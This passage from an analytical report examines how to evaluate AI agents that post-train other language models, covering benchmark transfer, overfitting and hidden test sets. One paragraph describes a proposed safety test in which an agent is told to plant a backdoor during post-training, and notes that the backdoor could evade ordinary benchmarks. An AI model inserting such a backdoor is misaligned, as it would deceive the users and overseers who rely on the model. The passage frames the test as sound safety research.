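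But transfer doesn't require a variety of subjects. The CoreCraft training used 1,000 tasks from a single customer-support department, and its transfer ratios were at least as high. The model gained 11.4 points on 150 held-out tasks, 7.4 on τ²-Bench's retail section and 6.8 on Toolathlon, which gives ratios of 0.65 and 0.60. The work was still varied, though. An agent might have to check whether parts were compatible, work out a refund and write to the customer. Training one model on a single type of task and another on the same number of tasks of many types would help show whether that variety matters for transfer.

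Distillation could also spread a gain widely, because a student that imitates a strong teacher may pick up habits that are useful far beyond the training tasks. Again, it doesn't seem necessary. The CoreCraft model and Mercor's two Qwen models were trained with RL alone. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes AC-Small's predecessor, which also had no supervised fine-tuning before RL.

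Surge AI compared versions of its later model that had only one of the two training stages, and described in writing how their behaviour differed. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, the model often gathered the right evidence in the library task but never wrote the required file. After both stages, it completed the task. It also began to make several independent tool calls at once, which neither the starting model nor the SFT-only version did. This comparison supports the idea that reinforcement learning taught the model to complete its work, but it does not settle what caused the transfer. The later paper says the experiment was not designed to attribute transfer to either stage.

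Even the explanation for finishing is incomplete. Surge AI first wrote that the reward did not explicitly encourage these changes, but the paper describes a minimum reward that gave credit for finishing normally and using several tools. Mehta and colleagues did not train a version without the minimum reward.

Their evidence on checking is stronger, because running tests earned no specific reward. In 731 pairs of attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts that included a formal software test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The trained model also reread less information it had already seen, and added an average of 112 lines of code per attempt instead of 416. These measurements cover both successes and failures. The team's longer descriptions of the model's habits focus on tasks where it succeeded and the starting model failed, so they give a more favorable picture of it.

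A habit of checking its work could help a model with both library catalogues and software, but these figures don't prove that the habit caused the higher scores. One could test this by telling the starting model to run tests before submitting its work. If its score rose almost as much as it did after training, the training would have mainly taught a habit that a prompt can supply.

Surge AI also started with larger models, of 122 and 357 billion parameters, than the earlier experiments in which training transferred poorly, where models had at most 32 billion. Larger models may already have the necessary skills and need only learn when to use them. Mercor's repeat offers little support for this, since the gains of its 35-billion-parameter model carried over better to both OpenCode and Terminal-Bench than those of its 397-billion-parameter model. Mercor suggests that the smaller model's developers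 had given it more agent training beforehand. The smaller model also came to rely on writing code, which suited both tests.

Mercor tested changes to its training procedure on the smaller model. The most useful change, a different way of averaging the training loss, added 3.9 points. But Mercor scored these versions only on APEX-Agents, the target benchmark, so the comparisons explain the gain there but not the gains on other benchmarks.

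*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a paper from outside the two companies, describes a direct test of one possible cause. Researchers added small amounts of irrelevant information to what an agent saw during RL and left the task unchanged, which consistently improved performance in other environments. Simulated companies contain plenty of such distractions, including irrelevant files, incomplete records and conflicting dates, so a model has to learn to find what matters. The experiment used an eight-billion-parameter model in games and simple simulations, and no one has repeated it with office tasks. The paper also reports that realism was not a main factor in transfer, whereas Surge AI names realism as one reason for CoreCraft's success.

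### Similar benchmarks or useful work

The outside tests are a lot like the training. Toolathlon, τ²-Bench and the training tasks all put a model in a simulated workplace, give it tools and score the outcome. Robinson describes GDPval as the closest outside equivalent of APEX-Agents. A model could learn habits that help in such tests, such as always producing a file in the expected place, without becoming much better at the underlying work.

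That can't explain all of the gains, because SWE-Bench Pro involves a different kind of work from Surge AI's training tasks, and APEX is run without the tools. But the gains didn't extend to every benchmark. AC-Small gained 0.4 points on GPQA's science questions and lost 1.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, and neither change was statistically significant. Most plausibly, both companies' models learned better ways of carrying out long tasks, while their knowledge changed little.

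Such habits would be useful in an office, but the models still fail too often to work unsupervised. An employer who can't tell in advance which tasks the model will complete has to check them all. Surge AI's later model fails about two-thirds of Toolathlon's tasks. The CoreCraft model became more reliable, but the number of tasks it completed in all three runs rose only from 10 to 19, out of 108.

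Many agents in use today also run for fewer steps without human intervention than those in the tests. The CoreCraft paper cites a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of deployed agents took ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. Training a model to work alone for 40 turns might not make it any better at stopping for human help when it should.

AC-Small used about 2 million tokens per APEX-Agents task, four times as many as GLM-4.7. That may still be good value compared with a more expensive commercial model, but the benchmark scores don't show whether GLM-4.7 could have closed some of the gap with the same token budget, for instance by making several attempts and choosing the best.

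These experiments show that post-training can improve a model well beyond the tasks it was trained on, at least when people prepare the tasks and graders. They do not show that a trainer agent could achieve this within PostTrainBench's limits. Surge AI's later RL run used 64 Nvidia H200 processors, compared with PostTrainBench's single H100.

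## Proposed tests closer to real use

In the company experiments, people prepared the tasks and graders. A test of whether a trainer agent could produce similarly broad gains by itself would have to measure the models it trains outside the target benchmark, which PostTrainBench does not do.

Rank and colleagues intend to keep PostTrainBench running and release harder versions. They would replace target benchmarks as agents master them, and add newer base models and more scaffolds. These plans don't require a submitted model to do well outside its target benchmark or to be judged by real users. Thoughtful, which AI Engineer's *Karina Nguyen* describes as an AI product-research company, funds PostTrainBench and has committed to supporting it as an open benchmark. Nguyen, who founded Thoughtful, is also one of the benchmark's authors.

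Rank and colleagues suggest only one new kind of test, which concerns safety. They would tell an agent to do something harmful during post-training, such as inserting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), and see whether it succeeds and whether anyone can detect the attempt. A model with a backdoor could do well on every ordinary off-target benchmark, because none of them would contain the trigger.

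### Agent^2 RL-Bench

An agent can score well on PostTrainBench with supervised fine-tuning alone, so it never has to show that it can run reinforcement learning. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, set agents six tasks on three levels to test this. (Their group is separate from the Anthropic team behind the ten alignment failures.)

The lowest level is static training with a fixed rule for scoring answers, such as a program that compares the model's answer with the correct one. At the highest level, the weaker model acts in an environment, and the agent's code has to record and reward each attempt, train the model, and have it try again. The training data therefore change as the model improves. If the agent gets any part of this loop wrong, the model may learn nothing or learn from outdated attempts.

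The best result came from ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, where one agent raised the model's score from 5.97 to 93.28. It began with some supervised fine-tuning and then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i receives reward rᵢ, GRPO gives it the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards,

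so training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. When every attempt in a group fails, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that task. Suppose a model succeeds 6% of the time on every task and makes eight independent attempts at each. All eight will fail about 61% of the time. A little imitation first can raise the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work, which is also why Surge AI began with distillation.

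The agents achieved much less on other tasks. On DeepSearchQA, which tests answering questions by searching, the gain was 2.75 points, within the evaluation's noise. Reinforcement learning produced the best final model only on ALFWorld, and agents mostly relied on supervised training, as they do in PostTrainBench. Results also depended heavily on the language model inside the agent. In one scaffold, switching the agent's language model raised the gain on an interactive task from almost nothing to 78 points.

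Wanyi Chen and colleagues summarise these results but report no test of a trained model on a task other than its target. The 87-point gain on ALFWorld is therefore evidence of an agent's engineering skill, but it doesn't show that the model is better in general. Little of that gain may carry over to other tasks, since Xi and colleagues' 7B model had a transfer ratio of only about 0.05 after training in ALFWorld.

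The benchmark records every submission and every change to an agent's code, which would help researchers estimate the selection effect. A score is more trustworthy if the agent reached it on its second submission than if it took 40 submissions. Wanyi Chen and colleagues have released their code within RD-Agent, Microsoft's open-source tool for automating research and development, so others could add off-target tests.

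### Keeping the final test away from the agent

A benchmark for robotics has a cleaner way to separate practice from the final test. *RLE-Bench* (2026) contains 51 tasks in which a coding agent does the work of a robot-learning engineer, such as developing a controller or designing a mechanical part. Each task has six components,

τ = (I, E_dev, B, A, E_eval, M),

where I is the written instruction, E_dev is the environment in which the agent develops its solution, and B is its budget of time, computing and interactions. A specifies what the agent must hand in. The submission then goes to E_eval, a separate environment under the control of the verifier M, which scores it.

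Separating PostTrainBench's questions in the same way would remove most of the selection effect without making training more expensive. A realistic test of a trainer agent would also need outside benchmarks like those Surge AI used, because hidden questions can share the practice questions' peculiarities.

### Customised models for organisations

A company that wants a small model for its own work could provide a more realistic test. The company would give the agent records of past requests and a description of what it needs, but no scoring script, so the agent would have to decide what to measure. The company would keep later requests hidden, then have its staff judge the trained model's answers to them without knowing which model wrote each answer.

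Organisations already pay people to do this kind of training. Forrester's *The market is finally making fine tuned models happen* describes companies that have post-trained open models on their own data, including Thomson Reuters, whose model is called Thomson. It argues that better open models and training tools have made this affordable for many more uses. This is the demand roon predicted, but it does not show that agents can do the training.

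The most useful deployed case is in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, which describes an organisation that had to run its language models on its own machines because of rules about where data may be stored. The organisation kept adding models without retiring old ones, which left its processors split among too many systems. Its team studied errors in real traffic from more than 200 internal applications, then tried to make one smaller model better at following instructions, calling functions and handling the organisation's usual tasks. The paper reports that the resulting model beat a much larger one in all three areas and served half of the platform's traffic at lower cost.

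The team trained separate experts with GRPO and merged them with SLERP, which blends two models' weights along an arc instead of a straight line. Lambert describes a similar practice at larger developers. PostTrainBench tests only whether an agent can make specialists. An agent doing the team's job would also have to notice when a gain in function calling had harmed instruction following, and decide what to give up.

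Serving half of the traffic is a better outcome measure than a benchmark score, but it doesn't quite reflect users' judgement. The team was trying to consolidate applications onto one model, so the share of traffic depends partly on which applications the team moved. Complaints, repeated requests or a blind comparison with the old model would be better evidence of quality.

A second, less detailed case comes from ZenML's *Post-Training Data Curation and RL Environments for Production LLMs* (2026), which reports that the research company Bespoke Labs post-trained a model that recommends credit cards in Intuit's Credit Karma app. The model reportedly complied better with regulations, answered faster and cost less. Compliance is a useful measure because a recommendation that pleases a customer may still break the rules. But without published scores on unrelated work, this is evidence only that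 the model is good at its own task.

Neither case involved a trainer agent, as far as the published accounts show. Using one would also create a problem that public benchmarks avoid, because rules that prevent a company from sending its data to an outside model may also prevent an agent based on an outside model from reading the training examples. The company would then have to run the agent on its own machines, or let it work from descriptions and invented examples instead of the real ones. An agent that does well with unrestricted web access might do much worse under either condition.

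Private data protect well against contamination, because an agent can't find the hidden requests in a public dataset. Choosing requests from a later month would also test whether the model copes with changes in the work. But results from two companies would not be comparable, because one might have easier tasks or better records. To rank agents, researchers would need to have several of them train models for the same company.

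### Borrowing a test of workplace agents

Scale, which sells AI data and evaluation services, has a set of benchmarks called READY that can score such models. *Introducing READY*, by Xue, Chatrath and Zhu, presents the benchmarks as a way to decide whether an organisation can use an agent in a particular workflow. They measure how reliable the agent and its human reviewers are together, how much review they need, and what the arrangement costs. Scale Labs dates the accompanying paper to 4 September 2026.

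The agent first works through real cases and states its confidence in each answer. READY then searches for the cheapest division of labour that meets a chosen level of reliability, where the agent handles the cases it is most confident about and people handle the rest. The evaluators then fix that division and test it on new cases. The division passes only if the results show, with statistical confidence, that it meets the reliability target.

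If people handle a share h of the cases and get a fraction r of them right, and the agent gets a fraction a of its own cases right, the expected reliability is

R = (1 − h) × a + h × r.

For example, if an agent sends 40% of all cases to reviewers who are right 90% of the time, and is right on 80% of the cases it keeps, the overall reliability is 84%.

Xue and colleagues studied two systems with nearly identical accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but only 29.6% of the second's. If both systems had chosen cases for review at random, they would have needed almost the same amount, so the difference must come mainly from how well each system recognised its weak answers. Across 16 systems, this ability was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.12).

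Post-training can raise a model's benchmark score while making the model worse at signalling doubt. If an agent trains a model on thousands of confident solutions, the model may answer more questions correctly but sound just as sure when it is wrong. An employer would then have to check more of its work, even though its PostTrainBench score had risen.

Xue and colleagues built READY to test agents that do a job, not agents that train other models. To adapt it, one could run the weaker model through the same workflow before and after training, with the same scaffold and reviewers, and compare how much human review it needs. But the first two READY benchmarks cover only healthcare, and each result is specific to one workflow by design. Needing less review in one hospital process would not show that the trained model had improved at office work, so measuring transfer would require several workflows.

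The Remote Labor Index offers more varied professional tasks. It contains real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge each result against paid professional work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark was released, although newer models do substantially better. A small model of the kind used in PostTrainBench would probably fail almost every project before and after training, so the index could not detect a modest improvement. It might become useful if trainer agents worked on much larger models.

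In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents to go along with real usefulness, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Professionals often have to work out what the task is, and training a model on clear instructions may not make it better at that.

### Research as the test

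Post-training at a frontier laboratory includes research questions that have no ready-made score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the main questions of two papers that had been submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS but were not yet public, and gave each to an agent. The agents could not look up the answers because they were unpublished. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same problems, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

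One question was about the personas language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles a model's usual data. Each agent was based on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a 24-hour extension. Each also had $3,000 for model fees and additional credit for graphics processors.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who predicted the outcome expected an agent to get stuck in errors it could not fix. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

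The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They proposed ideas similar to those the original authors had started with, then abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing course, and no version was accepted in about fifteen rounds of self-review. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

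This helps to explain why the same kind of agent can do well on PostTrainBench. There, the agent can tell from a score whether each attempt was better than the last, so it can make progress by trying again even if its judgement is poor. A request for "a better assistant for our lawyers" comes with no score, so the agent has to decide what "better" means, notice when its test is too easy and give up on a plan that isn't working.

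Two papers are a very small sample, since an agent with a 30% chance of acceptance each time would fail twice in a row about half the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Still, the scores were far from borderline, and another run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex failed in nearly all the same ways. Anonymous review would not necessarily be more reliable, since NeurIPS's experiments suggest that about half of its accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again.

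Neither question required the agent to deliver a post-trained model for other people to use, so the study measures research skill more than the skill PostTrainBench tests. To apply the same design to post-training, an organisation that has trained a model but not yet released it could give an agent the original brief, data and budget, then ask its own team to grade the agent's model beside theirs. The team would know which compromises had been difficult.

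Some laboratories already use agents in their own post-training. Kirgis and colleagues note OpenAI's claim in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. This is more realistic than any benchmark described here, but outsiders can't check how much time the agent saved, and they point out that OpenAI does not mention Sol's contribution in its 81-page system card. "Helped" could mean that the agent fixed code while people made every important decision. The agent could also have saved weeks without making Luna any better than it would have been without the agent. An independent evaluator would need the project's records and, ideally, a similar project done without the agent.

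### A worked example

One could combine these ideas by keeping PostTrainBench's training task and changing the scoring. All the numbers in the example below are invented.

Three agents each train the same base model to do well on a public programming benchmark. The evaluators then score every submitted model on that benchmark, on 500 hidden programming questions of the same kind, and on six other benchmarks. They also collect 200 tasks requested by a software company's staff, such as explaining an error message, changing a function or summarising a customer's complaint. The staff accept or reject each answer without knowing which model wrote it.

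The "before" column gives the base model's best scores with a well-chosen prompt and worked examples, so learning a format that a prompt could have supplied doesn't count as improvement.

| Test (% correct or accepted) | Before | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, public questions | 40 | 78 | 62 | 70 |
| Programming, hidden questions | 40 | 66 | 60 | 68 |
| Arithmetic | 60 | 63 | 69 | 80 |
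| Competition mathematics | 10 | 6 | 13 | 18 |
| Science | 30 | 24 | 35 | 42 |
| Function calls | 50 | 41 | 62 | 66 |
| Creative writing | 30 | 19 | 38 | 40 |
| Health conversations | 40 | 25 | 39 | 22 |
| Average of the six other benchmarks | 36.7 | 29.7 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| Staff requests | 30 | 33 | 45 | 49 |

A wins easily on the public benchmark. It scores 12 points lower on the hidden questions, where C overtakes it. The base model scores 40% on both sets, so the hidden questions are no harder, and A must have benefited from contamination, selection or some other fit to the public questions. A still learned a lot about this kind of programming, because it gained 26 points on questions nobody had seen.

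A improves at writing short functions but at hardly anything else, and the company would notice as soon as someone asked it to do more. Its average on the six other benchmarks falls by 7 points. Dividing that change by its gain on the hidden questions gives a transfer ratio of −0.27, compared with 0.30 for B and 0.29 for C. The staff find A only slightly more useful than the untrained model, and with 200 requests the 3-point difference could easily be chance.

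C now looks best because it leads on the hidden questions, the average of the other benchmarks and staff requests. But its score on health conversations has fallen by 18 points, which doesn't show in the average because large gains in arithmetic and function calls offset it.

Suppose the evaluators exclude any model that loses more than five points on any benchmark. A fails on four of the six and C fails on health, so only B remains. B ranked last on the public target benchmark, where the order was A, C, B, and second on the wider average, where the order was C, B, A.

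Whether B should win depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who claims that an agent has produced a generally better model should have to show that the model didn't become much worse at something else. But the software company may not care about health conversations, and could reasonably prefer C. For a customised model, the organisation should choose in advance which abilities the agent must preserve, because once it has seen the results it can find a rule that favours almost any model.

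Each benchmark also needs enough questions to make the five-point limit reliable. If the measured change on each benchmark has a standard error of 3 points, a model that has lost nothing has about a 5% chance of appearing to lose more than five points on any given benchmark. With six independent benchmarks, about one in four such models would fail. Using four times as many questions would halve the standard error and reduce the chance to well below 1%. Anthropic's check on alignment methods had the opposite weakness, because it could allow a loss of more than ten points.

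Averages within a benchmark can hide losses too. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* proposes counting the questions a model answered correctly before post-training but gets wrong afterwards, separately from those it newly gets right. If a model's score on a 200-question test stays at 40%, it could be that nothing changed, or that the model now fails 30 questions it used to answer correctly and correctly answers 30 it used to fail. Gains on other questions don't compensate a company that relied on some of the lost answers. If the model samples its answers at random, some will change even without post-training, so evaluators should run the original model twice to see how many changes to expect by chance.

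Once the evaluators announce that all seven benchmarks count, agents will train for all of them, and the six "other" benchmarks will become targets too. This would still be a better test than the present one, because the agent would have to balance several goals in one model. But only the hidden questions and the staff requests would measure something the agent had not prepared for, and the evaluators would have to replace both regularly.

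The additional benchmarks would cost little to run, given the earlier estimate of just over $100 for a complete set of 28 models. Having people judge the answers would cost more. At three minutes per answer, judging responses to 200 requests from each of the 28 trained models and four base models would take 320 hours. A cheaper version could use staff judgements only for the few agents whose models do best on the automatic tests.

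### Why a cheap public benchmark is still useful

The table compares the options. Its ratings are rough judgements. The costs for PostTrainBench come from Rank's team, and those for the shadow evaluation come from Kirgis's team.

| Test | Realism | Cost | Repeatability | Secrecy of the final test | Resistance to overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | Low | At most about $1,750 for 28 runs | High | None | Weak, especially on small tests |
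| Agent^2 RL-Bench | Higher for training, low for use | Fixed budget for each task | High | Depends on how the grader is used | Uncertain |
| The worked example | Medium | Some staff time | High until the hidden questions leak | Good | Good if the questions change |
| Customised model | High | Much staff time | Low between organisations | Good | Good with later requests |
| READY, before and after training | High for one workflow | Reviewers' time | High within that workflow | Partial, since the testbed is open | Good for new cases, narrow otherwise |
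| Shadow evaluation | High | Up to $3,000 in model fees, plus processors and experts | Low, since each question works once | Good until publication | Good |

More realistic tests tend to be harder to repeat. *TrainExplorer*, which appeared in November 2026, could be compared with twelve other systems because all of them had results on the same 28 combinations of model and benchmark. A company's private project would not allow such a comparison, and few research groups could afford to run a shadow evaluation of a dozen agents. Without repeated runs, it would also be hard to tell whether one agent did better than another by chance.

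Public tests also let outsiders check what produced a score. Goel could link a jump in scores to better teacher models only because the records of the agents' runs were public. If a company announces that an agent's model passed a secret test, outsiders can't check how it passed.

A hidden test also becomes less secret as developers submit models to it and see the scores. Work by Dwork and colleagues suggests that reporting scores only rarely, or only as a pass or fail, would slow this down.

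Public benchmarks have a newer weakness because researchers now train agents on many tasks of the same form, as in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*. An agent that has practised hundreds of these tasks may improve at that form of task without improving at a project with an unclear goal. The agent itself can then overfit, even if it trains every model on clean data.

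The cheap benchmark is therefore most useful for screening many agents and studying how they work, with a smaller number then tested on hidden questions and with real users. Kirgis and colleagues also consider automatic tests and expert grading complementary. The easiest improvement would be for everyone who runs PostTrainBench to publish the trained models with their scores. Other groups could then test the models on benchmarks that neither the agents nor PostTrainBench's developers had planned for.
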